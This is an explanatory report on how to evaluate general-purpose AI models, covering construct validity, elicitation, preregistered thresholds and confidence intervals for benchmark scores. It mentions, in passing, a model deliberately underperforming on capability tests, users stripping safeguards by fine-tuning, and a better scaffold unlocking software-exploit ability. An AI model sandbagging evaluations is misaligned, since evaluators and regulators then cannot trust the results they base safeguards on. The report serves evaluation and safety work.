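# Criteria for rigorous evaluations of general-purpose AI models

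## What an evaluation is and where the criteria come from

A general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) is an AI model that can do a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many different products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, uses this term. Many researchers call the same thing a "foundation model".

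An evaluation is a planned test of what a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can do or tends to do, including the tasks, settings, scoring and analysis. Choosing the right test is harder for a GPAI model than for a spam filter, which has one job and makes mistakes that a tester can count. Evaluators of a GPAI model have to decide which of its many possible uses matter, find tasks that can stand in for them, choose how much effort to put into eliciting the behavior they are testing for, and then justify a claim about the world from a score.

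Developers and regulators can base decisions on the results of an evaluation. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, point out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all tie safeguards to test results in their safety policies. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate any general-purpose AI model that poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm. Bad results could plausibly lead the EU's AI Office to demand new safeguards or, in a serious case, to take a model off the market.

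### The main kinds of evaluation

The simplest kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that evaluators can run on one model after another. The items may be multiple-choice questions or open-ended tasks, and a language model often does the grading. In an agent task, the evaluator wraps the model in software, called a scaffold, that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps, and then sets it a longer job, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program. In red-teaming, testers attack the model to find weak points, for instance by trying to talk it out of a refusal. A human uplift study, usually a randomised trial, measures how much better or worse people do at a task with the model than with only ordinary means, such as an internet search.

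Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that multiple-choice benchmarks give tidy measurements but often neglect how a model interacts with users or its surroundings, so they predict real effects poorly. Red-teaming involves people, but it often lacks the controlled comparison needed to show what difference the model made. Uplift studies include that comparison, but they are slow and expensive, since repeating one on a newer model requires new participants.

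An evaluation can test a model alone or a product built on it. A chatbot on the market combines a model with filters, instructions and other safeguards, and it may behave quite differently from the model alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of leading AI developers, recommends testing both. It also recommends considering marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. A model's ability to recite dangerous instructions adds little risk if a web search turns up the same ones.

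### Capability and propensity

For the same behaviour, evaluators can measure capability, which is what a model can do when someone sets it up to do it, or propensity, which is what the model tends to do when left to itself. Paskov and colleagues (2024) describe this contrast as how a model *could* behave and how it *would* behave, though they call the second "alignment".

The difference between propensity and capability tests matters most when a model refuses a request, such as one for help with a cyberattack. In a propensity test the refusal is a result, but in a capability test it is closer to a failed measurement, because the model may have the knowledge and not show it. The evaluator then has to try other prompts, better tools or further training before drawing a conclusion. Evaluators call this work elicitation, and without it a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

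### What makes a test valid

Before scoring anything, an evaluator needs to know what ability or tendency the score is supposed to measure. This ability or tendency is called the construct, and it is distinct from the score itself, such as 70 right answers out of 100. One example of a construct is "the ability to answer graduate-level science questions," which comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies.

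Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an AI assistant makes people more skilled at programming, and records how fast they finish. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) warns against this kind of substitute, because a model can improve speed without making anyone more skilled. According to the paper, a measure can fail by covering only the part of the work that the model makes easier, or by rewarding something irrelevant, such as fluent and wordy answers.

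Internal validity is the degree to which a result is true of the test setting rather than produced by a flaw in the method. The 2024 paper includes an example from GPQA, a benchmark of very hard science questions. The researcher Kamilė Lukošiūtė ran it ten times, asking the model to reason step by step, and the scores were noisy. If an evaluator runs GPQA only once on each of two models, the higher score may be due to luck. Small changes in the wording of questions can also change the score a lot.

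External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test setting. Paskov and colleagues criticise Meta's safety testing of Llama 3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, on this ground. Meta tested how readily the model complied with requests for harmful content, but did not account for users removing its safeguards with a little extra training. The result may be accurate for the model as Meta released it, but it is a poor guide to what the model will do for someone who wants to misuse it.

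Reproducibility means getting consistent results again from the same data, code, settings and conditions. When a model is available only through a company's servers, those conditions can become unavailable. A researcher planning a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues, for their 2026 interviews, that a public model had begun refusing far more requests although its name hadn't changed, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Nobody outside the company can now repeat a test on that version, even with careful notes. The term "reproducibility" also causes some confusion. Kelly and colleagues use it only for repeating the same analysis on the same data, and use "replicability" for testing the same question with new data.

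A test can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, a benchmark with a wrong answer key is reproducible but useless, because it gives the same wrong score every time.

The boundaries between these properties are partly a matter of convention. In 2024, Paskov and colleagues counted construct validity as part of external validity. In the 2026 interview study, Paskov and a different set of co-authors made it a separate category, reasoning that whether a measure captures what it should comes before any question of cause and effect. Separating the two seems better. In the programming example, the gain in speed might be real and might hold in every office, but the study would still have shown nothing about skill. A reader who checked only internal and external validity could miss this problem.

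Most of this vocabulary is older than AI and comes from a tradition in the social sciences whose standard textbook is by William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell. That tradition has a further category, statistical conclusion validity, for errors such as drawing a firm conclusion from too small a sample. Kelly and colleagues keep that category, while the 2024 paper puts sample size and statistical power under internal validity.

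### The 2024 proposal

AI evaluators were slow to turn these ideas into common rules. *Under the radar*, a September 2024 study by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, reported that there was still "no agreed terminology or set of methods" for evaluating foundation models.

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* appeared two months later as a working paper, which RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, circulated before formal peer review. Patricia Paskov, Lukas Berglund and Everett Smith of RAND wrote it with Lisa Soder of Interface, a European think tank. They wrote that no standards existed to promote the quality or legitimacy of GPAI evaluations, and they proposed four aims that standards might serve: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The list of aims was unsettled, since the paper's abstract on the website of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning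 conference, has three aims under other names: robustness, results reproducibility and interoperability.

Portability, the least familiar of the four, means that organisations with different computers and software can all easily run and check the same evaluation. The practical reason for including it is that, under the AI Act, a model may be tested by its developer, the AI Office, or independent experts acting for the Office. If each has to rebuild the others' tests from scratch, little checking will happen. Some tools already helped in 2024, including Inspect, the UK AI Safety Institute's testing software, and a common format for agent tasks from METR, a non-profit evaluator. Portability is a somewhat different aim from the other three, because a test that runs on only one company's machines can still give a correct answer, but fewer people can check it.

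The authors did not expect a written standard to be enough, so they also proposed an EU taskforce of independent researchers to write the standards and keep them up to date. It could sit within either of two bodies set up by the AI Act, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, whose members must be independent of the industry, or the Advisory Forum, which would allow industry experts to join. The taskforce would publish revised standards regularly, perhaps every twelve months, and describe what sort of experiment would demonstrate each risk. It would also vet outside evaluators and audit the methods and results of evaluations, including those of the AI Office itself. Developers would commit to giving the taskforce documents and deep access to their models, including versions without safeguards.

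The paper acknowledges that the proposal could fail if the taskforce couldn't match industry salaries or moved too slowly to keep up with the models. It expresses more concern about two ways the proposal could do harm. Extra procedures could drive off new evaluators when skilled people were already scarce, and the mere existence of standards could lead everyone to believe the risks were under control. The second concern is hard to dismiss because, as the paper concedes, it would be difficult to tell whether the standards were working.

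### The 2025 list of practices

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* followed in May 2025. Paskov, Byun and colleagues shifted the focus from aims to working practices, which they collected from machine learning, statistics, psychology, economics, biology and other fields. They covered benchmarks and human uplift studies, and added suggestions that apply to many kinds of test. They dropped portability from the stated aims and kept internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

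The criteria are intended for developers whose models fall under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, outside evaluators, policymakers who have to judge whether an evaluation is rigorous, and academic researchers. The sponsors were Chris Anderson and Jacqueline Novogratz, the High Tide Foundation, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the Sea Grape Foundation and the Valhalla Foundation.

The suggestions cover four stages of an evaluation: design, implementation, execution and documentation. The example practices in the 2024 paper sort fairly easily into the same stages, and a hypothetical test of whether a model can find security holes in software shows how they fit together.

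At the design stage, the evaluators define the risk they want to measure, have security specialists check that the tasks resemble real attacks, and work out how many tasks they need for a meaningful result. If they plan to compare the model with human experts, they should also say whether those experts have AI help. Kelly and colleagues cite the 2025 paper on this point, because many of the capability thresholds now in use leave it vague. During implementation, the evaluators build the test. They put the tasks in random order, look for signs that the model saw the answers in training, and give it suitable tools and prompts. During execution, they keep the settings fixed and record them, along with the random seeds, the starting numbers that let someone else repeat a random process. They then document the method, the computing environment, the elicitation and how the test differed from real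 life, and release code and data where it is safe to do so. Outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's parameters or training data, so reproducibility depends on logs, prompts and similar records. Kelly and colleagues cite the 2025 paper on this point too.

Other groups soon used the list. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers readers to it for guidance on uplift studies, and *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) drew on it for a scheme for reporting test results. The EU's Code of Practice for GPAI models has the same three aims. These are signs of the list's influence and of how few alternatives there were, but they do not show that following the practices gives evaluators better answers. By its own account, the 2024 paper drew mainly on literature, current policy and its authors' expertise, in a field with sparse evidence.

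### Why the authors called it preliminary

The evidence for these criteria is limited, which is one reason to treat them as provisional. The 2024 paper describes its four aims as "a starting point", neither complete nor final, and the Frontier Model Forum calls its advice "preliminary thinking".

The other reason is that the models keep changing. A benchmark that works today may be worthless in a year because its questions have leaked into training data. Models can gain abilities abruptly, and people find new ways to use them and to do harm with them. A rigid standard would hold evaluators to outdated methods and might discourage them from inventing better ones. Paskov and colleagues think a standard with no way to revise it could be worse than having none.

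*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) concludes that existing practices, which evaluators designed largely for closed models, miss risks specific to open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The paper proposes four approaches to fill the gap and reviews 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. The complaint is much the same as the one about Llama 3 a year and a half earlier, but it applies to most of the field.

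### Five criteria

The literature since 2024 points to five criteria for a rigorous evaluation: a clear and valid claim, sufficient elicitation, reproducibility, independence and adequate reporting. The 2024 paper treated elicitation as only one practice under external validity, but it needs separate attention because too little effort on elicitation can spoil an otherwise sound capability test. The first three criteria concern whether a result is right, and the last two concern whether others can trust it. Readers have no good way of knowing whether a developer tested its own model properly if they cannot see the method, or if they suspect that the evaluator was not free to publish bad news.

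## Measurement theory: what claim a score can support

Suppose a developer gives a model 200 multiple-choice questions about faults in laboratory protocols. Each question describes a failed experiment and offers four explanations, one of them correct. The model gets 160 right, a score of 80%. The developer has to decide whether to release the model with its ordinary safeguards or add stronger ones. The developer mainly worries that someone with little training could use the model to make a biological weapon. Developers run tests much like this one.

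*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) separates a measurement (160 out of 200) from its interpretation ("the model is good at diagnosing faulty protocols") and from the claim based on that interpretation ("the model could stand in for an experienced laboratory scientist"). The framework comes from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, where validity is usually seen as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, not of the test itself. The paper quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Not every psychometrician agrees, but the view suits AI testing, where one group often writes a benchmark, another runs it and a third makes claims from the results.

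### From the decision to the score

An evaluation should start with the decision it will inform. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to settle why they are testing before they pick a benchmark, because the purpose affects everything from the choice of questions to the scoring. In a safety test, the purpose should include a threat model, which is an account of who might do harm and how. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) want developers to name the type of actor, the route to misuse and the capability that would help. Their sample text describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, and assumes that specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for them. Salaudeen and colleagues add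 that decision-makers should set how much risk they will accept before they look at results. Without these steps, a developer may build a sound test of an ability that has no bearing on the decision.

The next step is to define the construct. "Troubleshooting" is too loose, since it could mean anything from reading a protocol to rescuing a failed experiment at the bench. The International Network asks for a precise working definition, a statement of what it excludes, and separate measurement of any component skills. Here the definition might be "the ability to identify the fault in a written protocol for a common molecular biology technique". That excludes noticing a fault by looking at dying cells in a dish, and the manual skill to correct it. The ability has at least two components, knowing the technique and working out which step explains the bad result. If every question requires both,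 a wrong answer doesn't show which one the model lacked.

In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) borrow a scheme of four levels from the social sciences: a loose idea, an explicit definition of it, the instrument (here the questions and the answer key) and the individual measurements. They argue that machine-learning researchers often appear to go straight from the loose idea to the instrument, skipping the definition. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) offers a template that makes the definition harder to skip, because the evaluator has to state the *amount* of a *concept* in a *population* of *instances*. In the example, this is the share of correct diagnoses among all faulty written protocols for common molecular biology techniques. The population is the difficult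 part to fill in, because the developer then has to explain how its 200 questions represent it.

The evaluator needs a reason for the choice of tasks, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving that reason in the report so that outsiders can see the tasks are not arbitrary. The laboratory test could fail here if, for example, 120 of its 200 questions concern one technique. Its four options also let the model recognise an explanation that it could not have produced, and every question reveals that something is wrong, which a real user may not know. Evaluators are also tempted to choose tasks that a computer can mark, and the International Network warns that automated grading can lead them to test convenient substitutes for the real construct.

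Tasks don't always have to be realistic. Carro and colleagues describe a tradition of testing that borrows artificial tasks from cognitive science, because controlled tasks make it easier to rule out other explanations for a result. For example, a developer could write pairs of protocols that differ in a single step and check whether the model's diagnosis changes when it should. Nobody does this task in a laboratory, but it would be better evidence that the model follows the logic of the experiment than another hundred ordinary questions would.

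Even ignoring the margin of error, a score of 80% on a 200-question test with four options per question slightly overstates what a model knows, because guessing every answer would score about 25%. If the model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Setting that equal to 0.80 gives *k* ≈ 0.73, so a model that knew about 147 of the answers would typically get 160 right. Real models don't always either know an answer or guess blindly, but the calculation shows why the number of options matters. The score also applies to a particular set-up, which according to Carro and colleagues includes the model's version, the tools, the computing budget and whether the evaluators reached the model through an assistant or directly.

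The two remaining steps are a claim about the model and a claim about risk, and each depends on every step before it. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) points out that such an argument fails if an early assumption has no evidence behind it, however good the evidence for the later ones. If the answer key is wrong, for example, the conclusion is unsupported even if the risk to the public was estimated carefully.

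### What the 80% supports

The developer could use the score to support claims of very different breadth.

| Claim | What it needs | Does the 80% support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model got 160 of these 200 questions right in this set-up | A correct answer key and a record of the model and settings | Yes |
| It gets about 80% of new questions of this kind right | Varied questions whose answers were not in its training data | Yes, if the questions meet those conditions |
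| It finds faults when users describe experiments in their own words | Results on open-ended questions, or evidence that the two scores rise and fall together | Weakly |
| It has a general ability to troubleshoot laboratory work | Agreement with other tests of that ability, and evidence against memorisation | Not on its own |
| It helps a novice do the work | A comparison of novices with and without the model | No |
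| Its release makes a serious attack more likely | Estimates of who would try, and of what else would stop them | No |

The evidence starts to become insufficient at the third row. In the first two rows, the developer makes claims about the thing it measured, and Salaudeen and colleagues think the main questions are whether the test covers the right content and whether the result holds in other settings. They use "criterion" for something an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on a type of question, and "construct" for an abstract ability. A claim about a second criterion, such as accuracy on users' own descriptions, needs evidence that the first score predicts it. OpenAI's 2025 report on its o3 model shows this gap in practice. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI had turned a published multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols into open-ended questions to make it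 harder and more realistic.

To support a claim about a general ability, a score should also correlate strongly with other measures of that ability (convergent validity) and less strongly with measures of different abilities (discriminant validity). If the model does equally well when someone deletes the protocols and leaves only the four options, it is probably exploiting the way people write wrong answers, and the test has measured exam technique. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies much the same standard to published studies. Its rubric gives the top mark for construct validity only where researchers have clearly defined the construct's boundaries, distinguished it from related constructs, and tested or at least addressed alternative explanations such as memorisation.

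Salaudeen and colleagues find the same pattern when they apply their framework to GPQA. Experts wrote the benchmark's questions, which is decent support for the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The paper that introduced GPQA did not show that scores predict performance on other scientific assessments. It also did not show that the benchmark measures reasoning rather than specialised knowledge, so a claim about general reasoning has little support.

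The claim that a model "helps a novice do the work" is about people, so asking the model more questions can't establish it. A novice may not know what to ask, may not recognise a good answer, or may follow it badly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also distinguishes, for studies of AI help, between helping people do a task and making them more skilled at it. This distinction matters a great deal in education, but a finding that novices gained no skill should give little reassurance to a developer worried about weapons, because an attacker doesn't need to learn anything if the model's help is enough to finish the job.

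### Relative, bottleneck and threat-simulation assessments

Developers rarely try to prove the broadest claim directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common approaches, each of which supports a different claim.

A relative capability assessment supports the claim that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one. If the developer released an earlier model without special safeguards and judged it safe, and that model scored 92% on the laboratory questions, a score of 80% for the new model is mildly reassuring. The developer can also argue that the new model is about as capable as an older model that was made safe by particular safeguards, and apply the same safeguards. These comparisons rely mostly on automated benchmarks and take days, so they suit models that are well behind the leaders. They are less reliable near a threshold of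 concern, where a small gain on a benchmark could accompany a large gain in dangerous capability. A model that gains a new kind of ability may need separate tests even if its benchmark scores are lower.

Comparing two models does not remove the need for valid measurement, because an error cancels out only if it affects both models equally. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that using the same procedure on two models is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. If the new model refuses a fifth of the biology questions and the old one refuses none, identical prompts will produce a gap in scores that comes from refusals rather than knowledge. The International Network similarly advises always marking answers in the same way, but allowing prompts to differ when the aim is to find the best each model can do.

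In a bottleneck assessment, the developer asks experts what stops most people from causing severe harm, and tests whether the model removes that obstacle. The laboratory questions fit best here, if troubleshooting is a bottleneck. A poor result supports the claim that the obstacle remains, and the developer may count it as evidence if a novice using the model still performs well below expert level. But this is evidence against the risk of severe harm only if the experts picked the right obstacle. A model that fails a test of one skill may help an attacker in a way nobody tested, and an attacker could combine two models with different strengths.

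A threat-simulation assessment does not rely on the assumption about bottlenecks. For misuse by people, it is often a human uplift study, in which novices work through a safe stand-in for a long stretch of the real task. Of the three types of assessment, only this one provides direct evidence for or against the claim "helps a novice do the work", although the Forum says that it is often hard to distinguish from a bottleneck assessment. It is still a simulation, and the organisers give participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find.

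Turning a test result into a claim about risk requires figures from outside the test. One simple estimate multiplies the number of people who might attempt an attack, the chance that each would try, and the increase in the chance of success from using the model. If the model raises the chance of success from 2% to 4%, the estimate still depends just as much on the other two numbers, which the developer needs to get from intelligence analysts or forecasters. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is no agreed method for this step and that any approach involves a good deal of judgement.

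### Setting thresholds before the test

The developer has to say what score would change its conclusion about the model, whichever assessment it chooses. McCaslin and colleagues call the strongest kinds of threshold "rule in" and "rule out". A score above a rule-in threshold gives high confidence that the model has a capability at a worrying level, and a score below a rule-out threshold gives high confidence that it does not. For full marks under their standard, a developer has to state the score ranges, justify them briefly and say whether it set them before or after running the test.

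Their worked example is similar to the invented one. A developer has a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. The developer registers in advance that a lower score from the model would be strong evidence against expert-level ability, because the test is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence of that ability and a reason for further testing. If the developer with the 200 questions had adopted this rule, its score of 80% would only oblige it to test further.

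The two thresholds require opposite kinds of tests. A model that fails an easy test is unlikely to manage the real task, but passing the test is little evidence that it could. When a test is very hard and realistic, a pass is informative and a failure means little. A developer that wants to be able to reach either conclusion will therefore usually need more than one test, and for a long time hard tests were scarce. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, put out a call for tests that could rule in serious risks. It wanted tasks that challenge world-class experts, take them days or more, and leave the model to work out the steps. It expected that even these tests would need support from adversarial testing, experts in the field and tests after release.

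Thresholds should be set before the results are known, because almost any score can be made to look acceptable afterwards. Once the developer knows the model scored 80%, it can find a reason to put the danger line at 85%, perhaps because a panel of virologists averaged 86%. Someone who wanted to stop the release could find an equally good reason for 75%. Salaudeen and colleagues note that even when the measurement is perfect, a threshold that ignores the consequences of mistakes can produce an invalid claim. Missing a dangerous capability usually does far more harm than an unnecessary round of testing, which is an argument for a demanding rule-out threshold.

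The International Network calls preregistration, in which researchers fix their approach before collecting data, best practice for AI evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that preregistration guards against searching the data for a favorable result and changing the criteria for success afterward. But it says a fixed plan may sometimes be undesirable, because evaluators often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it. That is true of a young field, but it is a weak argument against registering a plan, since evaluators can change the plan and disclose the changes. An evaluator who finds that the answer key is wrong for 15 of the 200 questions can drop them, record when and why, and report the score with and without them. Without a registered plan, a reader can't tell whether questions were dropped to correct the test or to get a preferred score.

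### Why "cannot" is harder to show than "can"

An evaluator can show that a model can do something by finding one set-up in which it does it, but showing that it cannot requires a case covering every set-up that matters, including prompts nobody has tried and tools nobody has built. Carro and colleagues cite a philosophical account on which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed "if it 'tried'". On that account, a failure may come from a lack of ability, but it may equally come from a bad prompt, a refusal, a missing tool or deliberate underperformance.

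Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. In their best example, from cybersecurity, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the instances of a common type of software memory fault on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Another team, on Project Naptime, then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The first score was accurate for the set-up used, but it would have been wrong to conclude from it that the model could not exploit these faults.

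A positive result is also secure only for the tasks in the test, and only if the success was genuine and did not come from leaked answers. Barnett and Thiergart stress that a score predicts performance on other questions from the same set, but that using it to predict performance in the world requires assuming the questions are good proxies. The 80% score establishes that the model can diagnose many faults when tested with multiple-choice questions. It doesn't establish that the model can help a novice, although that is also a claim about what the model can do.

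Their conclusion about upper bounds is probably too strong if it means that negative results are worthless. They say themselves that, for misuse by people, evaluators need to consider only what people could get out of the model. An evaluator who can use a version that doesn't refuse, and train it further, may well get more out of it than an amateur attacker. So the developer can make a limited claim with some confidence, for example that novices using ordinary tools are unlikely to get expert-level help from this model over the next six months. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises developers to leave a margin for better techniques or to treat results as valid for a limited time. The claim is much harder to defend when the attacker is a well-funded state or when anyone can download the model. It is hardest to defend for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human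 tester brought out.

### The objection that general abilities resist definition

All of this assumes that evaluators can say what they are measuring, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Psychologists have been testing human intelligence for more than a century and are still working on the validity of their tests. Any definition of "reasoning" or "troubleshooting" precise enough to test will leave out something people mean by the word, and the choice of what to leave out may be fairly arbitrary. Companies also sell general-purpose models for uses that nobody has listed. On this view, a demand for precise constructs pushes evaluators towards small, tidy abilities and away from the ones that matter. Salaudeen and colleagues concede part of this. Psychologists at least have nomological networks, which map how abilities relate to each other and to test scores, but AI often has no such map.

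One reply is that a definition can be useful before it is final. If the developer writes down what it means by troubleshooting, a biologist can object that the definition leaves out the hard part, and a statistician can separately object to the test questions. Wallach and colleagues value this separation because it lets people who know nothing about machine learning join the argument about the concept. If the evaluator doesn't write the definition down, people confuse the two disputes and make little progress on either.

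Salaudeen and colleagues also reply that many decisions don't depend on the general ability. If scores on olympiad problems reliably predict scores on university algebra, a university can use them for that purpose without settling what mathematical reasoning is. Similarly, if scores on the 200 questions had closely tracked how much earlier models helped novices in realistic trials, the developer could use the scores as a warning sign without settling what troubleshooting is. It would still have to check that the relationship held for a new model.

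A developer can check scores against outcomes only where outcomes are available. For the gravest risks there are few or none, and nobody would run the experiment that could produce them. The developer therefore has to test a safe substitute and argue that it draws on the same underlying ability as the dangerous task. That argument depends on a definition of the ability, so the definition matters most for these risks, where the developer has the fewest ways to test it.

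## Statistics and repeated runs: how far a result can be reproduced

A score is inexact even when the construct is well defined and the answer key is correct. If the developer in the laboratory example wrote another 200 equally good questions, the model would probably not get exactly 160 right. The score could also change if the developer asked the original 200 questions again, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

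Chance affects a score through the evaluator's choice of questions and through the model's answers on a given run. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise, but only adding more questions reduces data noise.

### The margin of error on one score

When a model answers each of *n* questions once and gets a share *p* right, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is roughly the typical gap between the score and the model's accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar questions. A score of 80% on 200 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of about ±5.5 points, or an interval from 74.5% to 85.5%.

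Whether that margin matters depends on the threshold. The developer can be confident that the model's accuracy is above 60%, the undergraduate score in McCaslin and colleagues' example, but if the danger threshold is 85%, the developer can't be confident that the accuracy is below that.

The formula covers both kinds of chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. If the model has a probability *x* of answering a particular question correctly, the variance of *x* across questions is the data noise, and the average of *x*(1 − *x*) is the prediction noise. For right-or-wrong questions, the two always add up to *p*(1 − *p*). A model that always answers 160 questions correctly and always fails the other 40 gets the same score on every run, but its margin is still 5.5 points because it might have scored higher or lower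 on a different set of questions.

The usual method for calculating confidence intervals relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), a result about averages of large samples. It works badly on small tests, which are increasingly common because expert-written tasks are expensive. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The method fails completely for a model that gets 20 out of 20, because the standard error is then zero, as if the result were certain. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an adjustment from 1927 that is available in standard software. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 100%. For 160 out of 200, it runs from 73.9% to 85.0%, which is close to the CLT interval, so the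 developer loses little by using the simpler CLT formula.

A more common mistake is to count related questions as independent. Suppose the 200 questions concern only 40 protocols, with five questions on each. If the model either understands a protocol and gets all five right or misunderstands it and gets all five wrong, the developer really has 40 observations, and the margin grows from 5.5 points to 12.4. Most real tests fall somewhere in between. Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of questions in the same cluster:

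SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*))

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two different questions in one cluster, and *s̄* is the average score. If the model tends to get both right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller found that, for Anthropic's models, the correction roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The correction nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, but added only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

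### Comparing two models

Suppose the developer gives the same 200 questions to an older model, which gets 152 right, or 76%. If the developer treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 4.1 points. The new model is then ahead by 4 ± 8 points, which is too uncertain to show which model is better.

But both models answered the same questions, and the developer can compare them item by item.

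| | Older model right | Older model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New model right | 144 | 16 |
| New model wrong | 8 | 32 |

The two models' results differ on only 24 of the 200 questions. Scoring each question as +1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the older one is, and 0 otherwise gives an average of 0.04 and a variance of 24/200 − 0.04² ≈ 0.118. The standard error is √(0.118/200), or 2.4 points, so the gap is now 4 ± 5 points, which still just includes zero. If the models were equally good, the 24 questions would be like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 8 would happen about 15% of the time.

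Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, and it requires only the item-by-item results. If a developer publishes only the two percentages, readers can only use the unpaired margin of ±8.

Asking each question several times can help further. Wang measured both kinds of noise across more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to show a significant difference. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. The gain can be larger for closely related models, such as two versions trained from the same starting point, because the same questions are hard for both.

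Evaluators can estimate before running a test whether it has enough questions. A test's power is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. To detect a gap *δ* 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a paired test needs about 7.85 × *v*/*δ*² questions, where *v* is the variance of the item-by-item differences. With the *v* of 0.118 above and a gap of 4 points (*δ* = 0.04), the test needs about 580 questions. With the developer's 200 questions, it would detect such a gap less than 40% of the time.

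This is a serious problem for relative capability assessments. A result of "no significant difference" on a small test only weakly supports the claim that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one, because the test would probably have missed a real difference. The developer should instead decide how large a gap it could tolerate and check that the whole interval lies below that limit. Here the interval extends to almost 9 points.

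In a similar case, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. Few tests of specialised skills are that large, but asking each question more often partly compensates. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repetition would help less and less, because it doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of questions.

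### When every attempt fails

A safety test may end with no successes. Suppose an agent tries to break into a computer system *n* times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *π*, the chance of *n* independent failures is (1 − *π*)ⁿ. The largest rate reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the formula for small drug trials in which nobody has the side effect being studied.

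| Attempts, all failed | Approximate bound, 3/*n* | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150% | 78% |
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

The approximation is too high for small samples and absurd for very small ones. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends it only for samples larger than 30. The exact formula is just as easy to use for small tests. By that formula, ten failures in a row are still compatible with an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time.

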